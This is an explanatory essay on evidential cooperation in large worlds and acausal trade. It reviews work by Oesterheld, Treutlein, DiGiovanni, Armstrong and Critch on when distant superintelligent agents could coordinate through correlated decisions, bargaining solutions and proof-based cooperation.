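ECL needs agents who choose in similar ways but have different goals, because agents who want exactly the same thing have nothing to trade. Oesterheld describes an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and has already eliminated most of it. It can achieve one more unit of its own goal, or produce 100 units for distant agents who also value happy lives, art and science. Elsewhere, an agent who values art has filled her world with it but left a great deal of suffering, which she could now relieve while giving up little art. Both must decide whether to help others achieve their goals when it means giving up little of their own. If they reason alike about this decision, the first agent's choice to help is evidence that the second will help too.

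This assumes that an agent's goals are separate from its decision theory, which tells it how to pursue whatever goals it has. Oesterheld illustrates this with a donation game for sadists, where the prize is time spent torturing someone. If the sadists' choices are correlated, each does best by cooperating, and the result is more torture. He also observes that Yudkowsky and the researcher Brian Tomasik have quite different values, though both think non-causal considerations matter in decision theory.

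The reason for a choice determines what it is evidence of. Suppose Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it, and a few days later Bob hurts his left arm. Having seen Anna, we expect Bob to bandage his left arm, not his right arm or Anna's. She used the bandage to stop the bleeding, so her act is evidence about other people who are bleeding. Acting for a particular reason is no evidence about agents who do not know of that reason or do not care about it. For example, a player who cooperates on superrational grounds learns nothing from that choice about what nineteen others who think superrationality is ridiculous will do.

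For the same reason, an agent cannot use correlation to get everyone else to act for its benefit. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who proposes the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". If everyone followed it, Dennis would get $43 in the twenty-player donation game and the others would get $36 each. But Dennis chooses the rule because it is best for him, and nobody else has that reason. Another player, Dana, has a corresponding reason to favour a rule that exempts Dana. If all twenty players reason this way, they all defect and get $5 each.

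A superintelligence that wants only paperclips is in the same position. If it turns its whole region into paperclips, this is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are also pursuing their own goals, but not that they are making paperclips. It has grounds to expect help only if it acts on a rule that the others have equally good reason to follow, such as helping with one another's goals when this takes few resources.

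### Do only near-copies correlate?

One objection is that an agent may be correlated only with close copies of itself. Such copies would probably share its goals, and in Treutlein's formal model an agent cannot gain from trade if it is certain that it will meet only its own type. Oesterheld replies that a very wide range of minds could use the same decision theory. Agents that follow EDT, for example, can differ in what they want and in how they work out their conditional probabilities. He concedes that settling the question requires a better formal account of how agents should learn and choose.

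He also argues that weak correlations can be enough if there are many of them. Suppose 99.99% of distant agents are not correlated with us at all, and the remaining billion are. If our cooperation makes each of that billion 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators.

Oesterheld denies that this is merely a tiny chance of an enormous prize. He compares it to drawing many balls from a box in which one ball in a thousand is blue. Any one draw is unlikely to be blue, but we can be confident of drawing some blue balls eventually. The comparison holds only if the distant agents decide mostly independently of one another, which is hard to guarantee because agents who all resemble us probably resemble each other too. There might instead be a 1% chance that our choice matches all billion of theirs and a 99% chance that it is unrelated to any of them. The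 expected number of extra cooperators would still be 10 million, but most likely there would be none.

Accepting superrationality is also not enough to make two agents correlated. One player might cooperate with anyone who accepts superrationality, while another cooperates only with people whose whole way of thinking resembles hers. When they meet, the first cooperates and the second defects, although both have followed superrational reasoning. Correlation holds between particular decisions, so two agents who agree on a simple choice may differ on a complicated one.

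DiGiovanni (2025) gives a newer version of the objection in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He outlines a model of decision-making in which agents would plausibly be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He applies his doubts to humans and early AI systems, and thinks the same doubts probably extend to advanced superintelligences.

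If DiGiovanni is right, the agent's correlation with those who share its goals could make cooperation counterproductive. Suppose there are two equally large groups with different goals, and each time an agent cooperates, its own group's goal loses 1 unit and the other group's goal gains 3. Suppose also that when one agent cooperates, each other member of its group becomes 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate, and each member of the other group only 1 point more likely. For each pair of agents, one from each group, the first agent's goal then loses 0.2 units on average and gains 0.03. With these payoffs, cooperating helps the agent's goal only if it increases the other group's likelihood of cooperating by more than a third as much as its own group's.

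### Could the correlations be negative?

If some distant agents tend to do the opposite of what the dominant agent does, its cooperation would be evidence that they defect. Oesterheld thinks this is unlikely to matter. Suppose we believe that 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered superrationality cooperate, and then learn that a randomly chosen one cooperates. Most people would raise their estimate slightly, but if that agent were negatively correlated with the rest, we would have to lower our estimate. A few eccentric agents may follow our reasoning and do the opposite, but evolution seems unlikely to produce many of them.

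Large groups also cannot be full of negative correlations. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. The general limit follows from a short calculation. Give each of n agents the value 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects. The variance of each value is at most 1/4. The variance of the total equals the n individual variances plus the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Since a variance cannot be negative, the average covariance between two agents is at least

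−1/(4(n − 1)).

For a million agents, this is about −0.00000025, whereas the average covariance can be as high as 0.25. On average, then, an agent's covariances with all the others add up to between −1/4 and (n − 1)/4. An individual agent could still be an exception, like a lone contrarian among a million conformists. But unless the dominant agent has some reason to think it is one, its positive correlations will probably matter more than its negative ones.

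Oesterheld thinks an agent could not make itself negatively correlated with others on purpose so that it could defect while they cooperated. An agent that is not already correlated with the others gains nothing by the change, since it can defect without it. If an agent is already positively correlated with them, its decision to make the change is evidence that they will make it too. He compares the plan to promising to name the 100th digit of π and then saying "six" in the hope of making that digit a six.

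### Would greater intelligence strengthen the correlation?

Hofstadter's original argument required only that the players be rational and know this about each other, not that they have similar minds. If the problem has one rational answer, each player who works it out learns what all the others will conclude. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity, partly because in practice nobody can assure distant agents that they are all rational. But common rationality could strongly correlate the decisions of superintelligences, since they would presumably make fewer mistakes.

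Suppose two agents are each trying to work out whether it is rational to cooperate, and each starts out thinking that both answers are equally likely to be right. Each reaches the wrong answer with probability e, and their mistakes are independent. Their answers match if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e². The probability that an agent assigns to the other cooperating should therefore be (1 − 2e)² higher if it cooperates itself than if it defects.

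| Chance of error, e | How much more likely the other is to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 30% | 16 percentage points |
| 5% | 81 percentage points |
| 1% | 96 percentage points |

The calculation assumes that there is one rational answer regardless of what the agents believe about each other. That may be false in a prisoner's dilemma. Two EDT agents should cooperate if they believe their choices are strongly correlated, and defect if they believe their choices are independent. Intelligence can help them reason correctly from either belief without determining which one they should start with.

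The effect can also disappear once an agent knows which choice is rational. If it is certain that cooperating is rational and that the others are rational, it already expects them to cooperate. Its own defection would then look like a private mistake and give it no evidence about their choices. This is a problem for EDT, which relies on the agent's beliefs at the time it chooses. An agent using LDT avoids the problem by considering what would follow if the shared procedure produced a different answer.

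Clever people have not converged on cooperation. When Hofstadter ran his game with twenty friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated. One player, Scott Buresh, assumed that everyone would think as he did. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he predicted six or seven cooperators and calculated that defecting would pay him about three times as much as cooperating. He used the similarity between the players to predict their choices but treated his own choice as unconnected with theirs. Superintelligences might reason better, but believing that everyone thinks alike does not by itself lead to cooperation.

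### How knowledge weakens the correlation

The devious postal worker removed the reason to cooperate by telling each player what the others would do. For an EDT agent, the evidence disappears when

E[other cooperators | I cooperate, and the news] ≈ E[other cooperators | I defect, and the news].

Here E is the expected number. Oesterheld notes that good news would have the same effect. If the clerk had said everyone else would cooperate, each player would still have earned $5 more by defecting.

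Even imperfect information can be enough. In Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. An EDT agent believes there is a 90% chance the other player will match its choice. It then receives a report of what the other player will do, which is right 90% of the time whichever choice the other player makes.

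| What the agent has been told | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| The other will cooperate | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| The other will defect | 1.00 | 1.02 |

The agent cooperates without the report but defects whichever report it receives. If both players receive such reports, they will both defect and get 1 each, although each could have expected 1.8 without them.

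People behave similarly. In experiments that Oesterheld cites, 97% of players defected after learning that the other player had defected, and 84% defected after learning that the other had cooperated. Only 63% defected when they did not know the other player's choice. We would expect this pattern if people treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's choice until they learn what the other player did. The standard explanation, however, is that the players were irrational, and Oesterheld doubts that acausal reasoning plays much part in everyday human decisions.

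### An agent that can model distant civilisations

A dominant agent might work out for itself what distant agents are like. It could still see some galaxies that it can no longer reach, because the light it sees left them long ago. It would have to infer what happened elsewhere, perhaps by simulating how planets form, life evolves and civilisations build superintelligences. It would not know which of these civilisations existed in any particular place, but it could estimate how often each kind arose and what that kind tended to do.

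A simple model illustrates how quickly such research could weaken the correlation. Suppose the agent initially considers every fraction of cooperators among distant superintelligences, from 0 to 1, equally likely, and regards itself as a typical member of the group. If it cooperates, its estimate of the fraction becomes 2/3, and if it defects, 1/3, a difference of 33 percentage points. After it has observed the choices of n simulated superintelligences, the difference is 1/(n + 3), which is about 8 points with ten simulations and 0.1 points with a thousand. In a population of a trillion, 0.1 points would still represent a billion agents, so the agent's estimate has to be extremely precise before a very large population stops mattering.

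Other agents also become harder to simulate the more they resemble the simulator. If a distant superintelligence decides by simulating others, an accurate simulation of it must include those simulations. Some of them may be of agents like the dominant agent, which run simulations of their own, and so on without end. Two such agents cannot both wait to see what the other does, so at least one must decide while still uncertain. A dominant agent could therefore know what nearly every weaker civilisation will choose but be unable to find out what its equals will choose, so its own choice could remain evidence about theirs.

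The essay *Acausal normalcy* suggests that distant agents could reason about each other using arguments or formal proofs instead of simulations. One agent's proof can refer to the other's without reproducing it, which avoids the endless nesting of simulations. Such proofs could also strengthen a correlation between the agents. Proving that its counterpart would cooperate if it did would give an agent a reason to cooperate, whereas learning the counterpart's choice outright would remove that reason. However, these proofs generally require detailed knowledge of how the other agent works, and agents beyond each other's reach would have to rely on guesses about what kinds of agents exist.

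Using mutual models in this way comes close to acausal trade, where each agent acts on its prediction of the other. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a set of replies to objections to ECL, distinguishes ECL from acausal trade. In acausal trade, an agent does something for another on condition that the other does something in return, whereas in ECL it only takes its own choice as evidence that the other will choose the same way. Oesterheld treats superrationality as a special case of acausal trade in which the agents know enough to infer the correlation without detailed models of each other.

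An agent might also protect the correlation by avoiding information about other agents. An EDT agent that understood the effect of the reports would refuse to read them if its refusal was evidence that similar agents would refuse too. Oesterheld warns human researchers that, until they have committed to a policy, finding out whether other agents cooperate could be harmful.

An updateless agent could read the reports safely and use what it learned to help others more effectively. If it found that no other agents existed, it could stop spending resources on them, as it would under a sensible policy made in advance.

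In Oesterheld's account, an agent that adopts updatelessness makes a commitment that covers only information it receives from then on. For a superintelligence that had already worked out what distant civilisations do, adopting it would come too late to preserve the correlation with them. To restore the correlation, it would have to reason as if it did not know some of what it had already learned, and it is unclear how much it should set aside.

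### Are the correlations subjective?

"Correlation" here describes an agent's uncertainty, not a pattern in observed choices. If two similar machines both cooperate a thousand times in a row, their recorded choices never vary, so the record shows no statistical correlation. But someone who did not know what either machine would do could still treat one machine's choice as strong evidence about the other's. Oesterheld explicitly uses the term in this sense, which depends on what the observer already believes.

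This raises a difficulty for ECL, because an agent deciding whether to help must ask what distant agents would do if it helped and if it did not, and only one of these situations will occur. Suppose A thinks a distant agent is 90% likely to help if A helps and 30% likely if A does not, while B thinks the chance is 60% whatever A does. Even if A helps and they somehow learn what the distant agent did, they can test only their forecasts for the case where A helps. They could agree on every established fact of physics and mathematics and still disagree about how much difference A's choice makes.

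Such disagreements could prevent cooperation even between agents who have read each other's code. Suppose X considers making a commitment that it hopes will get Y to cooperate. X's methods for reasoning about programs predict that Y would react badly, so X doesn't make it. Y's own methods predict that Y would have cooperated in return. Because X never makes the commitment, neither finds out who was right, and they could repeat the mistake indefinitely. Talking might not help, because X would also have to predict how Y would act after each possible message.

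Treutlein analyses ECL using dependency equilibria. A dependency equilibrium is a set of beliefs about what all the players will do, in which each player's choice has the best expected outcome conditional on making it. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation can be a dependency equilibrium if the players expect their choices to match, and mutual defection can be one if they think their choices are independent. Treutlein proves that any outcome better for everyone than an ordinary equilibrium, where each player takes the others' choices as given, can also be a dependency equilibrium. So the requirement that beliefs be consistent does not determine which correlations agents should believe in. His model also assumes that all players share the same prior beliefs about what kinds of agents exist, and he leaves relaxing that assumption to future work.

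One reply is that agents do not form these forecasts arbitrarily. Before deciding, an agent does not know which of its conditional forecasts it will be able to test, so it uses the same methods for all of them. Agents will replace methods that repeatedly make poor predictions about mathematics and computer programs with better ones. Two agents who disagree about a distant civilisation could compare how well their methods have predicted other programs' behaviour, and rely more on the better method. Superintelligences that had never met might arrive at similar methods because those methods work best.

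This might not happen. As programs become more complicated, the number of questions about what they would do may grow much faster than the number of answers an agent can check. Agents could then predict everything they observe equally well and still disagree about what would have happened otherwise. They could sometimes choose at random to test forecasts they would normally leave untested, but a random defection could end cooperation that was going well. No experiment could reveal how a civilisation beyond the light cone had responded. One proponent of the objection is still mildly optimistic, and puts the chance that superintelligences would fail to coordinate for this reason at about 20%, an intuitive guess that assumes they are only trying to coordinate.

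Another suggestion is that agents could create a correlation by both following the result of a third computation. This might be a simple procedure for finding a fair compromise, which each agent could study more easily than it could study the other. If both commit to the result before calculating it, their acts will depend on the same answer. They would still need to choose the same procedure without communicating, and each would need to believe that the other would follow it. If the dominant agent were wrong about this, it would give up resources for agents who did nothing in return, and it would never receive a signal revealing the mistake.

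## When would distant correlations change what such an agent does?

An EDT or LDT agent may regard its choices as evidence about distant choices and still find that cooperating costs more than it brings in. Oesterheld derives the break-even point for two similar agents who choose at the same moment. Each can take a reward c for itself or give the other a reward b, so c is the cost of cooperating. P(C|C) is the probability that the other cooperates if the agent does, and P(C|D) is the probability that the other cooperates if the agent defects. The two options are then worth

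cooperating: P(C|C) × b

defecting: P(C|D) × b + c.

A defector always keeps c, and also receives b if the other happens to cooperate. Cooperating is therefore better when

b > c / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

If the two agents always choose alike, the denominator is 1, so the benefit only has to exceed the cost. If each is 80% likely to match the other, the denominator is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the benefit must exceed 5/3 of the cost. At 55%, the benefit must exceed ten times the cost. The same formula gives the 75% threshold in Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating costs 1 and earns the other player 2.

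The case for cooperating depends on how much more likely the agent is to receive help if it cooperates than if it does not, rather than on how likely help is overall. An agent that is 95% sure of receiving help whatever it does has no reason to give any. An agent that sees a 25% chance of help if it cooperates and a 5% chance if it does not should cooperate when the help is worth more than five times what it gives up by cooperating.

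### How weak correlations add up

Few distant agents will match a dominant agent 80% of the time, so Oesterheld relies on their numbers. In one of his examples, cooperating makes each of a billion agents 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, which yields 10 million more cooperators. But those 10 million will not all be helping the same agent. In another of his calculations, n agents with different goals make perfectly correlated choices. Each can produce c for its own goal or b for each of k others picked at random. If they all help, an agent has a k/n chance of benefiting from each of the n helpers, so it expects n × (k/n) × b = kb. The number of agents cancels out because a larger population has more helpers but also more agents to help. If each act of help reaches one agent and the correlation is only 1 percentage point, b must exceed 100 times c, however large the population is.

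Numbers make a difference when many agents share each goal, since an agent that wants more art in the universe gains from art anywhere. Suppose s agents hold each goal, and cooperators spread their help evenly, so that each goal has s potential helpers among the agents with other goals. When the dominant agent cooperates, every other agent becomes more likely to cooperate by d. The dominant agent's goal gains sdb from the extra help. It loses c from the agent's own act and (s − 1)dc from like-minded agents who become more generous too. Cooperating is worthwhile if

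b > c × [1/(sd) + (s − 1)/s].

| Agents who share each goal, s | How large the benefit must be when d is 1 percentage point |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 100 times the cost |
| 10 | More than 10.9 times the cost |
| 100 | More than 1.99 times the cost |
| 10,000 | More than 1.01 times the cost |

With enough agents, a correlation of 1 percentage point is almost as good as a perfect one. This assumes that the agent is as strongly correlated with agents who have other goals as with those who share its own, which DiGiovanni doubts. If the correlation is 20 points with like-minded agents and 1 point with the rest, the benefit must be about 20 times the cost in a large population, and adding more agents does not lower that figure.

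Many distant agents may never have thought about superrationality, and would benefit from the agent's help without being any more likely to help others themselves. Oesterheld thinks the agent can safely leave out these agents' goals when it can identify them. Other superrational agents know that this rule will not exclude them, so they have the same reason to adopt it. Narrower rules are riskier, because an agent that looks for excuses to leave out some of the other cooperators has evidence that they are doing the same to it.

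### Which conditions does dominance make easier?

Oesterheld lists further conditions for a partner. It must care about the state of the world, not only about its own acts or experiences, and its concern must extend to regions where other cooperators live. Others must be able to work out what it values and act to promote it. Finally, cooperation must leave all the partners better off than if each had pursued its own goal.

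He imagines aliens called Namuhs, who think about Newcomb-like problems even more readily than humans do but care only about other Namuhs. Their bodies cannot exist under our physical laws, so nothing anyone does here can help them. Human concern also tends to fade with distance. Most people in rich countries would rescue a child from a nearby pond but give little to charities that help children far away. Dominance does not by itself widen an agent's concern. An agent that wants paperclips anywhere in the universe could gain from distant cooperation, while one that wants them only in its own region could not.

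Power helps much more with finding out what distant agents value. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* considers a woman who wants to devote her career to preventing suffering on a vast scale, but wonders whether she should instead work for a compromise between her values and those of agents whose decisions are correlated with hers. The essay argues that this would matter for her only if enough of those agents have different values and she can find out what those values are and how common each one is. A human can do little more than speculate about this from evolutionary psychology, but a dominant agent could learn far more from simulated civilisations.

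The agent's estimates of other agents' values would still have to be fairly accurate. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile. For example, a machine that had learned all of them except the desire for variety might replay one excellent experience forever. Oesterheld thinks such a world would be worth more than Yudkowsky suggests, and adds that a superrational agent does not need to match one particular set of values. Help that slightly misses one species' values will suit another's if the values of evolved beings vary continuously, but it may help nobody if those values form small clusters with wide gaps between them.

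The dominant agent might avoid weakening the correlation by using its simulations to study what distant agents want but not how they decide, if it could separate the two. A human is less likely to lose the correlation, because no human will soon learn what distant civilisations chose.

A dominant agent can also do far more for others than a human can, since it controls most of the resources in a light cone. But this doesn't guarantee that trade is worthwhile. Oesterheld describes a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples. Each has a hundred tons of steel. If each uses some of it to make the other's product, they both lose as much as they gain. If they became more efficient the more they made of one product, trading would leave them worse off. To benefit from trade, they would need a further condition, such as steel that makes better staples in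 the queen's universe, or goals that become harder to advance as more resources go into them.

Capable partners can also be hard to help. In another of his examples, a civilisation of superb mathematicians wants only new and interesting theorems. Outsiders do not know which theorems the civilisation already has, and would probably prove only theorems the mathematicians could have proved themselves. Dominant agents elsewhere might be similarly hard to help if they valued knowledge. They would be easier to help if they valued things that someone has to produce in every region, such as happy lives.

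Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few implications for how people on Earth treat each other, since they usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. He suggests that humans should mainly try to ensure that their more intelligent descendants cooperate superrationally. The Center on Long-Term Risk did some of the research on ECL, but its *Overview* of that research says the subject is not currently one of the centre's priorities. A dominant agent would have more reason to pursue ECL, because distant agents are the only trading partners of comparable power it could have.

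### ECL as a bargaining problem

Agents who have decided to cooperate must still choose how much to do for whom. Treutlein illustrates this with Alice, who has 10 units of a resource, and Bob, who has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her. Bob's goal has diminishing returns, and r units that one of them spends on it are worth √(2r) to him. If both spend everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

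They can both do better. Suppose Alice spends 1 unit on Bob's goal and Bob spends 2 units on hers. Alice gets 9 + 2 = 11, and Bob gets √2 + √6, or about 3.86. Bob gains because the first unit Alice spends on his goal does more for it than the last 2 units he was spending on it himself. Many other divisions would also leave both better off, and they must arrive at the same one without communicating.

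Treutlein suggests they might do so by using the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the outcome that maximises the product of the two agents' gains over what each would have had without a deal. Here Alice and Bob would each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, giving her about 11.3 and him about 3.84. Nash derived this rule from a few general principles. Agents who cannot talk might each find those principles plausible on their own, and so might choose the same rule.

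In the full model, a large number n of players live in separate universes. Each player has a type, which consists of its values and its circumstances, and it does not know the others' types. All players start with the same prior beliefs about how common the types are, and each then updates on its own type. A player of type t ends up assigning probability p(t′|t) to any other player's being of type t′. Its expected utility is

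what it does for itself + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′|t) × (what a player of type t′ does for it),

where the sum runs over all types, including its own. When n is large, the first term hardly matters. A player's gains depend almost entirely on what all the others do. A compromise is then good for players of type t if

Σ p(t′|t) × (gain from a player of type t′) ≥ p(t|t) × (loss from a player of type t),

with the sum now covering only the other types. Players gain nothing from types they are certain do not exist. Differences in belief reduce the gains too. If players who value art think that players who value science are rare, they will expect little in return for supporting science.

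The model takes the dependence between players' choices as given and does not explain how to measure it. A player's doubts about whether others are similar enough to cooperate are part of its beliefs about their types. Treutlein also assumes that a player's utility is the sum of separate contributions from each universe. This assumption fits someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, but not someone who cares about average happiness.

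Without that assumption, even perfectly correlated agents may be unable to coordinate. Oesterheld adapts a game of Hofstadter's in which twenty players each decide whether to send a telegram. If exactly five send one, those five receive a billion dollars each; otherwise nobody gets anything. If the players all reason alike and don't randomize, either all twenty send a telegram or none do. Their best option is for each to send one with probability 1/4, which produces exactly five telegrams only about 20% of the time. Distant agents would have a similar problem if they all wanted a particular theorem proved somewhere but saw no value in a second proof.

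Treutlein proves that a compromise wastes possible gains unless every player maximises the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. Suppose Alice gives up 1 unit of her goal to produce 3 units of Bob's, while Bob gives up 2 units of his to produce 1 unit of hers. Both could be better off if each did slightly more for the other's goal, so they have not yet reached the best compromise. They reach it when both are willing to exchange one goal for the other at the same rate.

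Researchers disagree about how to set the weights. One approach rescales everyone's utilities so that they vary by the same amount and then adds them up. Oesterheld considers a version of this promising, but Treutlein objects that it could leave some players worse off than not taking part. The problem is clearest when resources are unequal. A millionaire who gave equal weight to a beggar's goals would spend half her fortune on them and receive almost nothing back. The Nash bargaining solution avoids this because it never leaves anyone worse off than with no deal.

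But that rule depends on what would happen without a deal, which Treutlein finds unclear. The obvious possibility is that each player would pursue its own goal. In some bargaining theory, however, each side prepares a threat to improve its position, and he shows that counting such threats can leave a player worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Distant agents make no explicit threats, but he thinks threats might still matter, for the same reason that hypothetical bargaining might.

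Treutlein finds that under the Nash bargaining solution, a smaller group can also do better by breaking away from the general compromise. He proves that some stable compromise always exists if utilities add up across universes and a group that leaves expects the others to respond in the way that is worst for it, among the responses that are efficient for them. But if the others would return to pursuing their own goals, there may be no stable compromise. One reason is that cooperation between two players can harm a third, for example by ending a project that benefited her without her contributing.

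New information can also make an agent want to abandon a compromise. In an example from Oesterheld, two agents will each control a distant machine that makes cake. Both machines will make the same flavour, but the agents don't yet know which. The first agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the second has the opposite preference. Each can send itself 1 unit of cake or send the other 1.2 units. If the flavours are equally likely, both benefit from agreeing to send all the cake to whoever likes the flavour more. Each then expects 0.5 × 2.2 × 2 = 2.2 units of utility, compared with 1.5 if they keep their own cake. If the machines turn out to make vanilla, the first agent gets nothing under the agreement and would now prefer to keep its unit. An updateless agent would stick to the agreement. Treutlein simplifies by assuming that players can commit in advance or will never learn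 enough to want to change their minds, which is less realistic for a superintelligence that studies the universe for billions of years.

His model has a finite number of agents, although a universe large enough for ECL is most likely infinite. The players would also have difficulty forming their beliefs, because each must predict how the others will choose given each of its own options, while they try to predict the same thing about it. A player cannot settle its beliefs before choosing, since its commitments may affect what it should expect the others to do. A commenter on an earlier draft considered this difficulty an important reason to doubt that ECL has practical implications for humans.

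### Acausal trade

Because of this difficulty, Treutlein concludes that there is no sharp line between ECL and acausal trade. ECL relies on similarity between agents. Acausal traders can be quite different from each other, but each must predict what the other would do, including how the other would respond to being predicted. Treutlein thinks that only superhuman AI systems are likely to manage this, though humans might be capable of ECL.

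Suppose agent T's goal takes a lot of time to achieve and agent S's goal takes a lot of space. A time-rich region can produce 10 units of T's goal or 1 unit of S's, and a space-rich region can produce the reverse. Each agent is equally likely to find itself in either kind of region. If each agent pursues its own goal, it produces 5.5 units of that goal on average. If each instead serves whichever goal suits the region it is in, together they produce 10 units of each goal on average.

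T should serve S in a space-rich region only if S's behaviour depends on whether T would do so. Let h be the probability that S exists and would help T if and only if it predicted T's help. T loses 1 unit by helping S when T is in a space-rich region, and gains 10 units if S helps in return when S is in a time-rich one. The trade is therefore worthwhile for T when 10h > 1, or when h is above 10%. This is the correlation threshold again, except that prediction links the choices instead of similarity.

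T cannot do better by letting S commit first and then backing out. S never sees what T finally does, and acts on a prediction of T's whole policy, including any plan to back out. S will therefore not help T if T plans to back out, unless S predicts badly, in which case T has little reason to help S at all.

Similarity and prediction can also combine with ordinary concern for others. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which help is worth twice what the helper gives up. If we ignore interactions among the three factors, an agent should cooperate when C + R + K is greater than 0.5, where C is the effect of its choice on the other's probability of cooperating through similarity, R is the effect through prediction, and K is the weight it gives to the other's welfare relative to its own. Values of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.15 would be enough together, although none would be enough alone. A machine that wants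 only paperclips has a K of zero, so it needs a higher C + R than a kinder agent would.

### Cooperation by proof

The most precise results on cooperation through prediction come from the theory of program equilibrium, the subject of AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). The theory covers games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code and then choose a move. A pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, examines such a game, a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Soares and Fallenstein's.

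One simple program cooperates only if the other program is identical to itself. Two copies cooperate, and neither player would gain by submitting something else. But adding a single comment to one copy makes both defect. A more flexible program, called FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is large enough. They might seem bound to defect, since each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he saw face the question initially got it wrong.

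The explanation is Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove the statement "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p. Let p be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. Their source code shows that if p has a short enough proof, each will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate. The system can therefore prove that if p is provable, p is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove p, and the FairBots find this proof.

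The original theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching eventually. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length and used it to show that two programs with different code will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof that the other will. The proof search must go far enough, and its limit must grow with the length of the opponent's program. FairBot cooperates only if it finds such a proof, so it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, assuming that its proof system does not prove falsehoods.

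No signal can carry a dominant agent's source code outside its light cone, so a distant FairBot could not read it. The dominant agent could prove things about programs that distant agents might be running, but proving that a program would cooperate does not show that anyone runs it. The distant agent would also have to guess the dominant agent's program, or enough about it to complete its own proof. If each had a one in ten chance of guessing well enough, and their successes were independent, both would succeed one time in a hundred.

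Agents can cooperate without seeing each other's full source code. In one game, each player submits a threshold and then sees only the distance between the two thresholds plus a random number from 0 to 1, drawn separately for each player. A player cooperates, by helping the other, if this sum is no higher than its own threshold. If both choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. If one lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, it defects 20% of the time, but the difference between the thresholds also makes the other defect 10% of the time. The change leaves the first player worse off if it gains more than twice as much from being helped as it loses by helping. Each player needs only one number about the other, but agents outside each other's light cones cannot receive even that and must estimate their similarity by reasoning alone.

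### Why trade networks might shrink

Treutlein calls Stuart Armstrong's 2017 series on acausal trade the most important earlier work related to his own. Armstrong concluded that most of the difficulties with such trade were practical, though he had expected to find subtle theoretical problems. Agents might all be so unusual that working out which ones exist would be nearly impossible. Their goals or decision methods might be incompatible. Some designers might deliberately build agents that refuse to trade acausally.

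Agents might also disagree about fairness. Suppose a trade would produce a surplus of 10, and one agent refuses any deal that gives it less than 6, while the other insists on at least 5. They will make no deal, although both would have gained from one. Agents willing to accept less could reach agreement more often, but others would then have a reason to demand more from them or extort them.

Losing partners also makes the remaining ones less generous, because they have less to gain. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease". Treutlein reproduces it in a model with two goals, where agents have equal resources and each agent's spending on a goal has diminishing returns. For a simple numerical version, suppose that, from each type's point of view, a share p of agents hold the other goal, and that everyone adopts the same fair compromise. In the first case, spending a share x of an agent's resources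 on a goal produces √x units of it. In the second, it produces ln(1 + 1000x) units.

| Share with the other goal, p | Resources given to the other goal, square root | Gain from trade, square root | Resources given to the other goal, logarithm | Gain from trade, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 80% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.9% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

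With square-root returns, cutting the share of partners from 10% to 1% reduces the gain more than a hundredfold. With logarithmic returns, the gain falls much more slowly, because even a small gift does a great deal for the other goal. So the amount of trade depends heavily on how quickly agents run out of good ways to advance their goals. An agent that values each additional star as much as the last would have little reason to trade unless its region were especially well suited to someone else's goal.

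Armstrong also considered agreements that would include every possible agent, whether or not it existed. The agents would merge by maximising a single joint utility function, which would remove the problem of finding partners. But he could not see why an agent that already existed would accept a deal that gave it nothing at the time, or how agents would agree on a common starting point and exclude logically impossible ones.

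He replies that there may be so many potential partners that a lot of acausal trade happens anyway. He thinks such numbers are probably necessary, because trading with partners who exist only in an agent's imagination involves so much guesswork. Large numbers help when each correlation is weak, because an agent can expect many small effects to add up to more than what it gives up by acting. But if suitable partners are a small proportion of all agents, a larger population makes no difference, since the calculations in the table already assume an unlimited one. If only 1% of agents had the other goal and returns grew with the square root of resources, a dominant agent should give that goal about one ten-thousandth of its resources.

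## What happens to cooperation when stronger agents can help weaker ones but not the reverse?

In a bargain or a trade, each agent has something to offer the other, but this may not hold when one is more powerful. A strong agent may be able to help a weak one with little sacrifice, while the weak one can do nothing in return. The strong agent may also depend on a still stronger one that it could never repay, so that each agent can help only those weaker than itself.

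Ordinary reciprocity fails when weaker agents cannot help stronger ones. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) summarises what reciprocity requires. Direct reciprocity ("I'll help you if you help me") is possible when individuals interact repeatedly. Indirect reciprocity, helping those who help others, can work in one-off encounters if observers witness them and keep track of reputations. Both give an agent an incentive to help only if its help eventually causes somebody to help it. The agent has no such incentive if nobody it helps can influence anybody who could help it.

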